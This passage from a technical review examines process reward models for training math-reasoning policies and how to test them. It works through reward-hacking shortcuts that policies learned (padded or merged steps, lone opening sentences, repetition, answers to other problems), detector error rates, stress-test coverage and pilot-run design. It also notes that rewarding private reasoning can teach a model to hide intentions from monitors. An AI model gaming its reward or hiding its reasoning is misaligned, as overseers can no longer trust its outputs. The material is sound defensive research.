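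VeriGate needs a reference answer for every problem, so it can't extend training to fields where no answer check exists. Its experiments support using step scores to supplement an answer check, but not to replace one.

### DeepSeek's case against PRMs

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 reasoning model listed PRMs among the approaches that had not worked. DeepSeek gave three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the training process. DeepSeek accepted that PRMs can help to rank solutions and guide search, but considered the benefits too small for the computation PRMs add to large-scale reinforcement learning.

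Later work has weakened the objection about labels more than the others. Rahman and colleagues annotated 788 steps without seeing the automatic labels. The majority vote of 16 checks matched their annotations on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for a single check. uPRM used no labels or reference answers, and it produced higher average accuracy than the answer check for both mathematics policies.

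Reward hacking is a real risk, but it no longer looks inevitable. Every PRM-only run by Cheng and colleagues ended in hacking, as did every policy that Gadetsky and colleagues trained with human labels. But two policies completed training with uPRM, and ScalePRM's final verdict outperformed an answer check once the format rules were in place. These policies had at most 7 billion parameters, and the uPRM runs lasted only 532 updates. The results show that a run can finish before the policy finds a way to exploit the reward, but a more capable policy, or one trained for longer, could still find one. ScalePRM also does little to answer the complaint about compute, since a 14-billion-parameter model had to critique all 16 solutions to each problem.

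These experiments support DeepSeek's point that a step is hard to define. DeepSeek presented this as a difficulty in labelling, but the policies also learned to change where one step ended and the next began. Depending on the formula, they split simple arithmetic into dozens of steps or put a whole solution into one. Even if a developer fixes the definition of a step before training, the policy can still vary how much reasoning it puts into each one.

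## Coverage and false alarms in stress tests

Policies trained on step scores have learned to pad their solutions, merge their steps or stop after one sentence. To catch this, developers can check individual reasoning chains during training or check the PRM before training starts. Either check can miss a fault or raise a false alarm, but the consequences of these mistakes differ.

If a check flags a chain during training, the developer can drop the chain or withhold its reward. A false alarm then discards one chain that wasn't gamed, while a miss lets one gamed chain, whose score the policy has raised without better reasoning, affect one update. Training repeats this decision thousands of times, so errors accumulate even at low rates. Declaring a whole PRM unfit is a single decision, but a mistake has more serious consequences. After a false alarm, the developer discards a usable PRM and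 has to replace it, and a miss can ruin the training run.

### EST-PRM's detectors

Shihab and colleagues tested three rules for flagging chains, using Math-Shepherd as the PRM. Below, x is the original chain, A(x) is the altered one, and S is the score the PRM gives a chain.

The critic rule combines the PRM with the Llama critic, which scores a chain 1 (correct) or 0 (flawed). The rule takes the lower of the two scores for the altered chain and flags the chain if

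min(S(A(x)), critic(A(x))) > 1.1 × S(x).

The abstention rule uses conformal prediction, a method that sets a cutoff so that only a chosen share of ordinary cases falls beyond it. The team chose 5% and set the cutoff using 1,000 honest chains.

The length rule subtracts 0.02 from the chain score for each step. If the chain has n steps before the change and n′ after it, the rule flags the chain when

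S(A(x)) − 0.02n′ > 1.1 × (S(x) − 0.02n).

| Rule | Padded chains: caught / false alarms | Reordered chains: caught / false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 19% / 5% | 34% / 6% | 0.72 |
| Abstention | 0% / 1% | 0% / 1% | 0.53 |
| Length | 13% / 4% | 22% / 5% | 0.63 |

AUROC is the chance that a rule rates a random altered chain as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It averages over all cutoffs, including many that are unusable because they raise far too many false alarms. At the cutoffs the team used, even the critic rule missed two thirds of the reordered chains and four fifths of those padded with restatements.

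### What the rules actually compute

The critic rule uses the minimum of the PRM's score and the critic's output, which is 0 or 1. If the critic returns 0, the minimum is 0 and the rule cannot flag the chain. If it returns 1, the minimum is the PRM's score. The rule therefore flags a chain exactly when the critic labels it correct and the PRM's score has risen by more than 10%.

The critic can therefore only remove flags. Without it, the rule would catch every inflated chain, or 22.4% of padded chains and 32.8% of reordered ones on the full test set. The reported 19% and 34% are close to those limits, and a different sample of chains could explain why 34% is slightly above its limit. The critic also removes flags where they matter most. Suppose reordering raises the score of a flawed chain from 0.50 to 0.60. If the critic detects the error, the minimum is 0 and the rule does not flag the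 chain. A rule that flagged chains with a high PRM score and a failing verdict from the critic would catch this case.

The reported false alarms are hard to explain. The critic rule cannot flag an unaltered chain with a positive score, because the minimum is at most S(x), which is less than 1.1 × S(x). The false-alarm rate should also be the same in both columns if Shihab and colleagues measured it on unaltered chains. They may have measured it on chains with harmless control edits, such as the neutral filler, but they do not say so.

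As printed, the abstention rule flags unusually low scores instead of inflated ones, because it defines a chain's strangeness as −S and flags the chain if this value is unusually high. Shihab and colleagues may have run the rule in the other direction, since they explain the zero detection rate by noting that altered chains do not reach the upper tail of honest scores. In either direction, a 5% cutoff should flag about 5% of the chains used to set it, not 1%, unless many chains tie at the cutoff. Reversing the sign would not make the rule much more useful. In GRPO, a gamed chain needs only to outscore the other chains in its group, so it can benefit from a score well within the honest range.

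The length rule makes padding harder to detect. If someone adds m steps to a chain of n steps, the rule's condition becomes

S(A(x)) > 1.1 × S(x) + 0.02 × (m − 0.1n).

With two restatements in a three-step chain, the score has to rise by 10% plus 0.034 before the rule flags it. A length penalty makes sense in a reward because it reduces the gain from padding, but in this detector it makes padding harder to detect.

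Shihab and colleagues write that the length rule cannot address reordering because the length stays the same, but their table shows that it catches 22% of reordered chains. The rule's formula implies a higher rate. When m is 0, the threshold is slightly below a 10% rise, so the rule should catch at least the 32.8% of reordered chains that count as inflated on the full test set. The rule also flags some unaltered chains. A ten-step chain that scores below 0.20 has a negative score after the penalty, and any negative number is greater than 1.1 times itself. This may account for some of the rule's false alarms.

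A more practical problem with the critic and length rules is that both need the original chain's score. In a live run, the policy writes the padded chain directly, so no original exists. A developer could create a comparison by deleting the restatements or trying other valid orders, then scoring the chain again. That would be a new detector with its own error rates, and it would at least double the number of chains to score. Only the abstention rule works on a single chain, and it caught nothing.

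The team set its cutoffs and measured false alarms on the same 1,000 honest chains, which tends to make the rates lower than they would be on new chains. The arithmetic below uses the published rates without adjustment, so its results are probably optimistic.

### When gaming is rare

Suppose a policy writes 10,000 chains and games 1% of them by reordering steps. The critic rule flags 34 of the 100 gamed chains, but it also flags 594 (6%) of the other 9,900, so only about one in 18 flagged chains is gamed.

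| Share of chains gamed | Gamed chains caught | Honest chains flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34 | 594 | 5% |
| 10% | 340 | 540 | 39% |
| 50% | 1,700 | 300 | 85% |

The flags become reliable only once gaming is common, and by then the policy has already learned the shortcut. If 1% of chains are gamed, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 6% to about 0.34%, with detection unchanged, for half the flags to be correct.

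High precision in a published test may therefore depend on how common gaming was in that test. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tested detectors on video games, simulated robots and similar tasks. Their combined detector caught 81.7% of the hacked episodes, and 78.4% of its flags were right. Experts had judged 21.3% of the episodes to be hacked, so these figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 6%, the same as the critic rule's. If only 1% of episodes had been hacked, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 12% of the flags would have been right.

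The total number of flags can be informative even when individual flags are not. With no gaming, the critic rule would flag about 600 of 10,000 chains, with a standard deviation of about 24. If the policy games 3% of its chains, the expected number is 684, 3.5 standard deviations higher. A developer could notice this rise and read a sample of the flagged chains. This method works only if the false-alarm rate stays constant, and harmless changes in the policy's style during training could shift that rate.

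The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the developer handles the flagged chain. If eight correct chains in a group all score 0.80 and a false alarm sets one reward to 0, the group's mean falls to 0.70 and the flagged chain gets an advantage of about −2.6, which strongly discourages correct reasoning. If the developer drops the chain instead, the other seven rewards are equal and the group produces no update. At a false-alarm rate of 6%, 39% of groups of eight correct chains contain at least one false alarm, so this choice would affect much of the training signal.

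Dropping chains is safe only if the false alarms are spread evenly. If they fall mostly on an unusual but valid method, the policy loses its examples of that method.

### Adding more checks

Because each detector misses so many gamed chains, developers might run several and flag a chain if any of them does, but this raises the overall false alarm rate. If three independent checks each have a 5% false alarm rate, the chance that at least one flags an honest chain is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Keeping the total at 5% would require a rate of about 1.7% for each check, and the stricter cutoffs would catch fewer gamed chains.

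The alternative is to flag a chain only if all the checks agree. The table applies both approaches to the 10,000 chains above, assuming that the critic and length rules make independent mistakes.

| Flag a chain if | Gamed chains caught (of 100) | Honest chains flagged (of 9,900) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic rule flags it | 34 | 594 | 5% |
| Either rule flags it | 49 | 1,059 | 4% |
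| Both rules flag it | 7 | 30 | 20% |

Flagging a chain when either rule is triggered catches 15 more gamed chains but adds 465 false alarms. Requiring both rules removes 95% of the false alarms but misses 93 of the 100 gamed chains. In practice, the two rules would often flag the same chains because both depend on a rise in the same PRM score, so combining them would change the results less than the table suggests. Combining checks that use different information, such as a PRM score and a test of whether the solution has a final answer, would probably help more.

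### What coverage can guarantee

Added checks are meant to raise coverage, the share of real faults that the checks detect. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) examines what coverage can guarantee. Shihab and Afrin, who also worked on EST-PRM, study edits that make a correct solution's final answer wrong but still raise its chain score.

Shihab and Afrin's method sorts edits into a grid by kind and size, with five of each. A search changes the edits it has already found, scores the results and keeps the most damaging edit in each cell. They count visited cells separately from cells where the search found a damaging edit. Visiting a cell without finding a damaging edit does not prove that the cell is safe.

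Fixing the faults in most cells does not limit the damage in the rest. Shihab and Afrin demonstrated this by simulating a grid of 576 cells with known severities, the highest of which was 1. They ran the search for longer and longer and reduced the severity of every cell it had covered to almost zero.

| Cells covered | Worst severity remaining |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
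| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |

Raising coverage from 55% to 82% left the worst case unchanged. Shihab and Afrin prove that no coverage below 100% can guarantee an improvement in the worst case, because the worst cell may be among those left out. Coverage does limit the average severity and the number of bad cells. But training pushes a policy towards whichever shortcut earns the most reward, so the worst uncovered cell may matter more than the average.

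A guarantee about the worst case needs a measure of distance between edits. Suppose every possible damaging edit lies within distance r of one that the developer has tested, and no tested edit raises the score by more than ε. If the rise can change by at most L per unit of distance, then no edit can raise the score by more than

ε + L × r.

The five-by-five grid does not supply a value for r. Two edits in the same cell can differ greatly in meaning, and new kinds of edit fall outside the grid. EST-PRM's detectors also have limited coverage, since Shihab and colleagues tested them only on padding and reordering. The detection rates do not measure how well the detectors catch one-sentence answers or solutions to a different problem, which are shortcuts that policies have found in training.

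Results on a real PRM fit the distinction between how common faults are and how large the worst one is. Shihab and Afrin fine-tuned a PRM on the damaging edits they had found, then attacked it again. The share of attacks that succeeded fell by at least half, from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, while the largest rise in score fell by less than half, from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212.

### False alarms about a PRM

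A sound PRM can also fail a stress test, and the simplest reason is that some of the test cases are invalid. The annotators for EST-PRM found that 11.3% of the reordered chains they read were no longer valid. A good PRM should give such a chain a lower score, but the test still labels the chain correct and counts the lower score against the PRM.

Shihab and colleagues write that 4,687 of the original 5,000 chains remain because they filtered out the invalid ones, but it is unclear how they did so. The annotators read only 500 altered chains. If these were split evenly among the three kinds of change, the reported rates imply about 27 rejections, far fewer than the 313 chains removed. Unreadable answers do not obviously explain the difference, because the team labelled those by hand. If 11.3% of all 5,000 reordered chains were invalid, there would be 565 of them, so about 250 invalid reorderings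 would remain even if every chain removed had been one.

For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that half of the chains are correct and that a PRM scores an invalid reordering as it would any flawed chain but otherwise ignores order. If 11.3% of the reorderings were invalid, the correlation between Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's scores and the labels would fall by about 0.05, compared with a measured fall of 0.035. Even if filtering removed half of the invalid reorderings, the rest could explain about two thirds of the measured fall. For Math-Shepherd, by the same calculation, invalid reorderings could explain at most about 0.04 of the measured fall of 0.152.

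The reordering results are therefore good evidence of a fault in Math-Shepherd, but the fall in Qwen's correlation could be mostly or entirely a correct response to the broken chains. Qwen's inflation rate does suggest a fault, because reordering raised the scores of 21.5% of its chains by more than 10%, when breaking a chain should lower its score.

A false alarm can also come from testing a PRM under an aggregation rule that the developer will not use. Shihab and Afrin found 44 damaging edits against Qwen2.5-Math-PRM when they averaged its step scores, and the largest increase in chain score was 0.294. When they used the minimum step score instead, they found only one. A developer who trains with the minimum would be wrong to reject this PRM because of the 44 edits found with averaging, although the one edit found with the minimum shows that this rule is not completely safe.

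The size of an effect also matters. Against an RLHFlow PRM, the same search found edits that raised the score, but by at most 0.005. A test that counts any rise would report a fault there. Shihab and Afrin recommend ignoring changes below a threshold set above the level of numerical error. That is sensible for judging a single score, but because GRPO magnifies small gaps, the threshold should also be small compared with the usual spread of scores within a group.

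### When the test and the PRM disagree about correctness

Some false alarms come from a difference in definitions. A PRM that rewards progress, the change in the chance of a right answer, should give a true restatement a score near zero. Adding two restatements would then cut the mean score of a three-step chain by 40%, but that of a ten-step chain by only about 17%. This would change the ranking of chains of different lengths, and EST-PRM could record a drop in correlation even though every step score was what the developer wanted. The drop would come from averaging progress scores, so someone testing only the PRM would wrongly attribute it to the PRM itself.

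The conflict is sharper for PRISM, which trains a PRM to reject later steps of a chain when they come too early. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a solution to a quadratic equation that states the root before simplifying. They want the PRM to reject the root at that point, even if it is right.

This makes sense when the later step depends on missing work. In the running example, however, b = 5 − 1 = 4 does not depend on a = 2·3 = 6. PRISM could still treat b = 4 as premature and train the PRM to prefer a = 6 as the first step. EST-PRM's reordering test puts b = 4 first and requires the score to stay the same, so a PRM that had fully learned PRISM's preference would fail it.

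If the score is supposed to measure validity, the order test is more appropriate here, since both orders are valid. But a developer who wants solutions that are easy to follow may reasonably prefer a conventional order. The two methods could be reconciled if PRISM used EST-PRM's existing record of which steps depend on which to select only later steps that rely on something missing. The PRM would then learn to reject a + b = 10 as a first step without learning to reject b = 4. Agrawal and colleagues report no test on reordered chains, so the size of the conflict in practice is unknown.

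### Why invariance and sensitivity pull apart

Responding to these problems by demanding that scores barely move under any small edit can backfire, as research on image classifiers shows. Tramèr and colleagues studied a model for recognising handwritten digits. For 87% of test images, a mathematical proof guaranteed that the model would keep giving the original image's correct label after any change of up to 0.4 in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then altered 50 images by hand within that limit, aiming to turn each digit into a different one. The model agreed with the labels that people gave the altered images only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the changes it covered included some that should have altered the model's answer.

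The size of a change doesn't reliably indicate whether it matters. Some small changes turn a 3 into a 5, while some larger ones leave it a 3. A model that ignores only changes too small to alter any digit may still react to larger harmless ones. Raising the limit to include those requires the model to ignore some changes that matter too.

This is especially true of mathematical text. Replacing b = 4 with b = 3 changes one character and makes the chain wrong, while swapping the first two steps moves two whole lines and leaves it correct. A limit on the number of changed characters therefore cannot separate harmful edits from harmless ones. EST-PRM avoids this problem by specifying the kind of edit instead of its size, but some of its reorderings are invalid, so a permitted kind of edit can still include harmful cases.

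Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance perfectly aligned with the labels is as hard as solving the original task. A distance is perfectly aligned if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different one. With such a distance, one could classify a new input by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. For PRMs, a perfect method of distinguishing harmless edits from harmful ones would be a perfect checker of solutions. Automatically generated stress tests will therefore contain some invalid cases unless they use only edits that a program can verify.

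The proof concerns limits based on distance and does not mean that every gain in invariance must reduce sensitivity. Tramèr and colleagues found that training on rotated and shifted digits, which keep their labels, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning* (2022), Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh reported preliminary results in which both properties improved together. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) found a trade-off even when a model was trained on both kinds of altered image, but some mixtures gave a better balance than others.

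The closest evidence on PRMs comes from reward models that score whole responses. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), models trained on both quality-changing and neutral edits were more robust than a model trained only on quality-changing edits. The neutral pairs were labeled as ties. This suggests that developers can teach a model both to detect changes in quality and to ignore neutral edits if the training labels distinguish the two kinds of edits.

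A stress test should compare how much harmless edits change a PRM's score with how much harmful edits change it. *Reward Under Attack* reports that stylistic edits changed PRM scores by less than 0.1, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much harmful edits change the scores. Suppose harmless edits change the scores of two PRMs by up to 0.04, while a planted error lowers the first PRM's score by 0.80 and the second's by 0.10. Both PRMs would pass a fixed tolerance of 0.05 for harmless edits, even though the error changes the first score by 20 times the largest harmless change and the second by only 2.5 times.

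### Choosing a threshold from the costs

The best threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the 10,000 chains, of which 1% are gamed, the critic rule prevents 34 misses and causes 594 false alarms. It is worth using only if a miss is more than about 17 times (594/34) as bad as a false alarm. Repeating this comparison for the combined rules identifies the least harmful choice for each ratio.

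| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 4 | No check |
| 4 to 21 | Flag if both rules agree |
| 21 to 32 | Critic rule alone |
| Above 32 | Flag if either rule does |

These boundaries change with the share of gamed chains. If 10% are gamed, the critic rule is worth using when a miss is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who sees signs of gaming should therefore lower the threshold for flagging chains, even though the harm from each kind of mistake has not changed.

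False alarms do less harm if the developer drops a flagged chain instead of giving it a reward of zero, so more of them are acceptable. Misses probably do the most harm early in training, because a rewarded shortcut becomes more common and affects many later updates. Shihab, Akter and Sharma also recommend setting thresholds by the relative harm of the two errors. They estimate that a stricter threshold would raise the share of correct flags from 78% to between 85% and 90%, but lower the share of hacked episodes caught from 82% to between 65% and 70%.

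The base rate may be reversed when the decision is about a whole PRM. Most of the published runs that relied only on a PRM's step scores ended in reward hacking, so unfit PRMs may be more common than sound ones for that use. Suppose four in five are unfit, and a stress test has the same error rates as the critic rule, catching 34% of unfit PRMs and wrongly failing 6% of sound ones. About 96% of its rejections would be right, so a failed test would be strong grounds for rejecting a PRM. A pass would only lower the chance that a PRM is unfit from 80% to 74%.

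The real error rates for this decision are unknown. Shihab and colleagues trained no policies, so we can't tell from their results how often a PRM that fails EST-PRM ruins a training run, or how often one that passes does. Estimating those rates would require testing many PRMs and then training policies on the scores from each, including those that failed.

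## Checks before a training run depends on step scores

A developer needs several kinds of evidence to justify training on a PRM's scores. A passed stress test is not enough on its own, and some of the evidence can come only from training.

### The argument for trusting a PRM

The case for using step scores as a reward needs four premises:

- Agreement: the scores match labels on chains outside the PRM's training data.
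- Stability: the scores barely move when someone changes a chain without changing its correctness.
- Sensitivity: the scores fall when someone breaks the reasoning.
- Resemblance: the chains that the policy writes during training resemble the chains in the tests.

If all four hold, a chain that scores well during training is probably correct. *Reward Under Attack* has a similar list: stability under rewording, sensitivity to broken logic, resistance to text optimised against the PRM, and rising accuracy in a policy trained on the scores. The last check doesn't assume resemblance, because it measures the result of training directly.

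The main weakness of agreement is that it is an average, so it can hide rare failures. In the earlier example, the policy stopped after the opening sentence once in 10,000 attempts. The PRM ranked every complete chain correctly, yet strong optimisation destroyed the policy's accuracy.

Stability tests usually change one thing at a time, but a policy can combine changes. Suppose rewording, restatements and reordering each raise a chain's score by 8%. Each change stays under the 10% threshold in EST-PRM, but together they raise the score by 26% if their effects multiply. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their changes are simple and that an adversary who adapts to the PRM may find further faults.

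Sensitivity tests measure whether a PRM detects mistakes planted in the reasoning. A PRM could detect all of them and still give full marks to a lone opening sentence, so a policy could score well by leaving the reasoning out.

The weakest premise is resemblance, the assumption that the chains the policy writes during training will be similar to the test chains. A developer can measure agreement, stability and sensitivity on a fixed set of chains before training, but can only predict resemblance, because the policy has not written its chains yet. Training also tends to reduce resemblance, because each update makes the policy write more of whatever scores highest. The results for the other premises are useful only if the policy's chains are similar to the ones tested. *Reward Under Attack* cites Coste and colleagues (2024), who found that over-optimisation is accompanied by a shift away from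 the reward model's training data.

A developer can keep the policy's chains similar to the original policy's by penalising drift, but this also limits what the policy learns. Under the penalised objective used earlier, with scores between 0 and 1, the optimal policy writes no chain more than exp(1/λ) times as often as the original policy did. With λ = 1 the limit is about 2.7, so a fault in one chain per 10,000 can rise to at most 2.7 per 10,000. But if correct chains score 0.80 and flawed ones 0.40, this penalty lets accuracy rise only from 50% to about 60%. With λ = 0.1 accuracy can reach 98%, but the limit is then about 22,000, which is too high to stop the same fault from appearing in every chain. Rahman and colleagues used a weight of 0.001 in their GRPO runs, which gives no useful limit.

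### How much a sample can rule out

Suppose a PRM accepts none of 300 wrong chains. If it accepts each wrong chain with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the false-acceptance rate is below about 1%.

A training run is so large that a rate of 1% still allows many errors. With 1,000 updates, 128 problems per update and 64 chains per problem, the policy writes

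1,000 × 128 × 64 = 8,192,000 chains.

If half of them are wrong, a false acceptance rate of 1% means the PRM would accept about 41,000 wrong ones, even though it made no mistakes in the test.

Rare faults are an even bigger problem. A fault in one chain in 10,000 would appear about 800 times in this run, even if training didn't make it more common. The table shows the chance of seeing it at least once.

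| Chains examined | Chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|
| 300 (the test) | 3% |
| 8,192 (one update) | 56% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 8,192,000 (the whole run) | Practically certain |

The policy is therefore more likely than not to write such a chain during its first update, but the developer has probably never seen one. GRPO can then reward the chain heavily. If one chain in a group of 64 scores higher than the other 63, and those 63 all have the same score, its advantage is √63, or about 7.9, however small the gap.

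The 1% bound also assumes independent chains. If the 300 chains come from 60 problems, with five chains each, a PRM that scores one chain wrongly will often score the others on the same problem wrongly too. With a correlation of 0.5 within problems, the sample is equivalent to about 300/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 100 independent chains, and the bound rises to roughly 3%. Adding chains from new problems therefore lowers the bound more than adding chains to existing ones.

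### Whether test scores predict training results

A leaderboard isn't enough to choose a PRM for training, because benchmark scores haven't been shown to predict training results reliably. Most of the evidence comes from reward models that score whole responses, and it supports using benchmarks more for selecting responses than for training.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) compared its scores with downstream results for 113 reward models and found that the scores strongly predict best-of-N performance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the result also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model lineage, which a benchmark that scores the reward model alone can't capture. *RewardBench 2* also cites Razin and colleagues (2025), who found that the spread of scores across a policy's responses to a prompt matters in addition to accuracy.

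*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark and the quality of the policy it produces. The benchmark tests how well reward models reflect individual users' preferences, and the paper reports that its scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. Benchmarks may therefore predict training results better when they closely match the intended use, but this finding doesn't show that the same is true for mathematical reasoning.

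The direct evidence on PRMs is sparse and less encouraging. In the ScalePRM experiments, the PRM with the higher ProcessBench score produced the less accurate policy. The size of the difference is uncertain because Rahman and colleagues report a gap of seven points in average accuracy in their training comparison, but a gap of three (42.1% and 45.1%) in their main results for the same three test sets. The order is the same in both, but two PRMs can't establish a general pattern. Math-Shepherd also did less damage than the Qwen PRM when used as the only reward for a small policy, despite being much worse at finding errors.

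Establishing a pattern would take many more training runs. Song and colleagues compared seven PRMs, and with that few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be unlikely to arise by chance. They used best-of-8 selection, which takes far less compute than training a policy with each PRM.

*PoEM* (2026) describes a way to predict a training result with less compute, by combining policies that developers have already trained on other rewards. In one test, the target was a policy trained on an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and the method combined five policies, each trained on a smaller reward model from the same family. On 325 of 347 prompts, the combination was closer to the target than a second policy trained on the large reward model was.

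This probably works best when the existing rewards resemble the new one. A weighted sum of the five smaller reward models explained 87% of the variation in the large model's scores among responses to the same prompt, while nine reward models from other groups explained 55%. A developer could measure this overlap before relying on the prediction. However, the test used rewards for whole responses. A combination of existing policies could also easily miss a shortcut that none of them has learned.

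### An order for the checks

The checks below start with those that require the least effort. Nobody appears to have tested the full sequence, so the order is an inference, but published experiments support most of the individual checks.

| Check | What published work supports | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the definition of a correct step and the aggregation rule | Both change how a PRM performs, and the reward formula changes which shortcuts a policy learns | Fixing them in advance makes the later checks more reliable |
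| Test on the policy's own chains | A PRM can help with ordinary chains and fail with those from reasoning models | Reading the highest-scoring chains will reveal rare faults |
| Test invariance and sensitivity together | A model can pass one test and fail the other | Passing both makes a failed training run less likely |
| Raise N in best-of-N | Larger pools can expose scoring errors | A fall in accuracy warns of trouble in training |
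| Run a short pilot | Training has exposed faults that other tests missed | The length of the pilot and the stopping rule |
| Repeat as the policy changes | Rewording changed scores far more after training than on ordinary chains | How often to repeat |

Before running any tests, the developer should decide exactly how the PRM's output will be converted into a reward, including where steps begin and end, how their scores are combined, and what reward a solution without a final answer gets. If the developer tries four aggregation rules and keeps the one that passes, that rule may be better than the others, or it may have faults that the test doesn't detect.

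Tests on the policy's own chains should use whole groups, because GRPO compares chains within a group. A useful measure is how often a wrong chain gets the highest score in a group that also contains a correct one. The tests should cover easy and hard problems separately, because an average dominated by easy problems can hide faults on hard ones. For example, Agrawal and colleagues found in their VeriGate experiments that the Qwen PRM gave low scores to many correct solutions on a hard problem set.

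Reading the highest-scoring chains greatly reduces the labelling needed to find rare faults. In the example of the lone opening sentence, a sample of 100,000 chains would contain about ten of these sentences, all scored above every real solution. A person would find them by reading the top 100 chains, but would have to read 30,000 random chains for a 95% chance of finding one. Generating 100,000 chains takes about as much compute as generating the chains for 12 updates of the run above. Lightman and colleagues used a similar principle to select chains for labelling in PRM800K. The method can't find shortcuts that the policy doesn't yet write, and it works less well when a fault raises the score only slightly.

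Invariance and sensitivity tests should use the same chains, so that the developer can compare the changes in score directly. The test set should also include the shortcuts that policies have found in published runs:

- an empty response, a greeting or a single opening sentence
- a correct first step with nothing after it
- a whole solution merged into one step, or split into dozens
- long passages of repetition
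- a clean solution to a different problem, alone or after a failed attempt at the assigned one

Scoring these examples takes almost no compute. If any non-solution receives a higher reward than the policy's typical genuine attempt, the developer should change the PRM or the reward formula before training. Merging or splitting the steps of a correct solution should leave its reward about the same.

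Raising N applies more optimisation pressure without changing the policy. The developer lets the PRM choose from larger and larger pools and checks the chosen answers against the true ones. For the PRM in the opening-sentence example, the results would be:

| N | Chosen chain is correct | Chosen chain is only an opening sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.01% |
| 8 | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| 64 | 99.4% | 0.6% |
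| 1,024 | 90% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 63% |

The decline is barely visible at N = 64. Choosing the best of N chains makes any given chain at most N times as likely, so small pools can't show what training will do to a very rare fault. So although a decline in accuracy is strong evidence of a problem, finding no decline is only weak evidence of safety. For example, the Qwen PRM raised accuracy when it guided ordinary models' solutions, but a policy trained on its lowest step scores collapsed within 100 training steps.

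### Designing a pilot run

A pilot run briefly trains the policy on the PRM's scores while a separate answer check measures accuracy. The check must use held-out problems and play no part in the reward, or the policy could learn to satisfy it too. The problems should also be ones the policy sometimes solves, because accuracy can hardly fall on problems it never solves.

*Reward Under Attack* recommends this kind of test before deployment but doesn't specify a stopping rule. With 500 problems and four attempts at each, the standard error from sampling is at most about 1.1 percentage points for each accuracy measurement, so a five-point fall between two checkpoints is at least three times the standard error of the difference. A reasonable rule is to stop the run after a fall of that size, or when the reward keeps rising over several checks while accuracy stays flat.

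Measuring accuracy every 50 updates would be too infrequent, since Cheng and colleagues saw one policy learn to repeat itself within five updates. At every update, the developer can track some warning signs that take almost no computation to measure, such as solution length, the number of steps and the share of solutions without a final answer. Agrawal and colleagues also tracked the share of responses that earned a high PRM score despite a wrong answer, and found that hacked responses overused certain stylistic words.

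The pilot's accuracy also needs to be compared with the untrained policy's, to show whether training helped at all, and with that of a run rewarded only by the answer check, to show what the same training could have achieved without step scores. Rahman and colleagues added a run rewarded by coin flip. Its accuracy stayed at the starting level, so the gains in their other runs did not come merely from more training.

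A pilot run that finishes without reward hacking provides little assurance about training beyond its own length. Cheng and colleagues' policies failed at training steps 270 and 361, so a 100-step pilot would have missed both failures. Repeating the pilot adds only limited assurance. If three independent runs all finish without hacking, the true chance of hacking per run could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. The accuracy checks and the stopping rule should therefore stay in place for the full run.

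As the policy changes, the developer should again sample chains and read the highest-scoring ones. A sensible time is when the average score or the style of the solutions has changed noticeably, because the earlier tests then covered chains that the policy no longer produces. After retraining the PRM to fix a fault, the developer has to repeat the earlier checks, because the new PRM may have different faults.

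### Matching the evidence to the use

A developer who only wants to rank finished solutions doesn't need all of this. Developers should require more evidence when they have fewer other signals to correct a scoring error. The table is a judgement based on the experiments so far, not an established standard.

| Use of the PRM | What limits the harm from a scoring error | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
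| Ranking finished chains | The error affects one answer and leaves the policy unchanged | Accuracy on the policy's own chains, at the N that the developer will use |
| Filtering beside an answer check | Wrong answers still earn no reward | The same accuracy test, and a check that the filter keeps unusual correct methods |
| One term of a reward | The answer check, if it has enough weight and covers enough problems | Invariance and sensitivity tests, scores for known shortcuts, and a pilot with the exact weights |
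| Sole reward | Nothing within the reward | Every check above, repeated pilots, and an outside measure of accuracy throughout training |

For a mixed reward, the most important number is how much the PRM overrates the best available shortcut, because the answer check has to outweigh that error. An overall F1 score doesn't measure this, but scoring the known shortcuts with the PRM gives a first estimate. A gate like VeriGate's needs less evidence than a mixed reward because the PRM can't outweigh a correct answer.

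If the developer wants sound reasoning as well as right answers, the tests should include human-labelled chains of reasoning that reach the right answer but contain flawed steps, because checking the final answer can't catch those errors.

When the steps are a model's private reasoning, rewarding them in training could also teach the model to hide intentions that people or monitoring systems would otherwise detect. For this reason, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend not showing automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026).

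### Where nobody can check the answers

PRMs would be most valuable on tasks without an answer check, but a pilot is also hardest to judge on those tasks. Agreement among the policy's own answers is a poor substitute for the check. Rahman and colleagues used it as a reward, treating the most common answer among 16 solutions as correct. Accuracy at first kept pace with training on the true answers, then collapsed after 150 training steps because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Agreement would have risen during that collapse, so it would also be a poor monitor.

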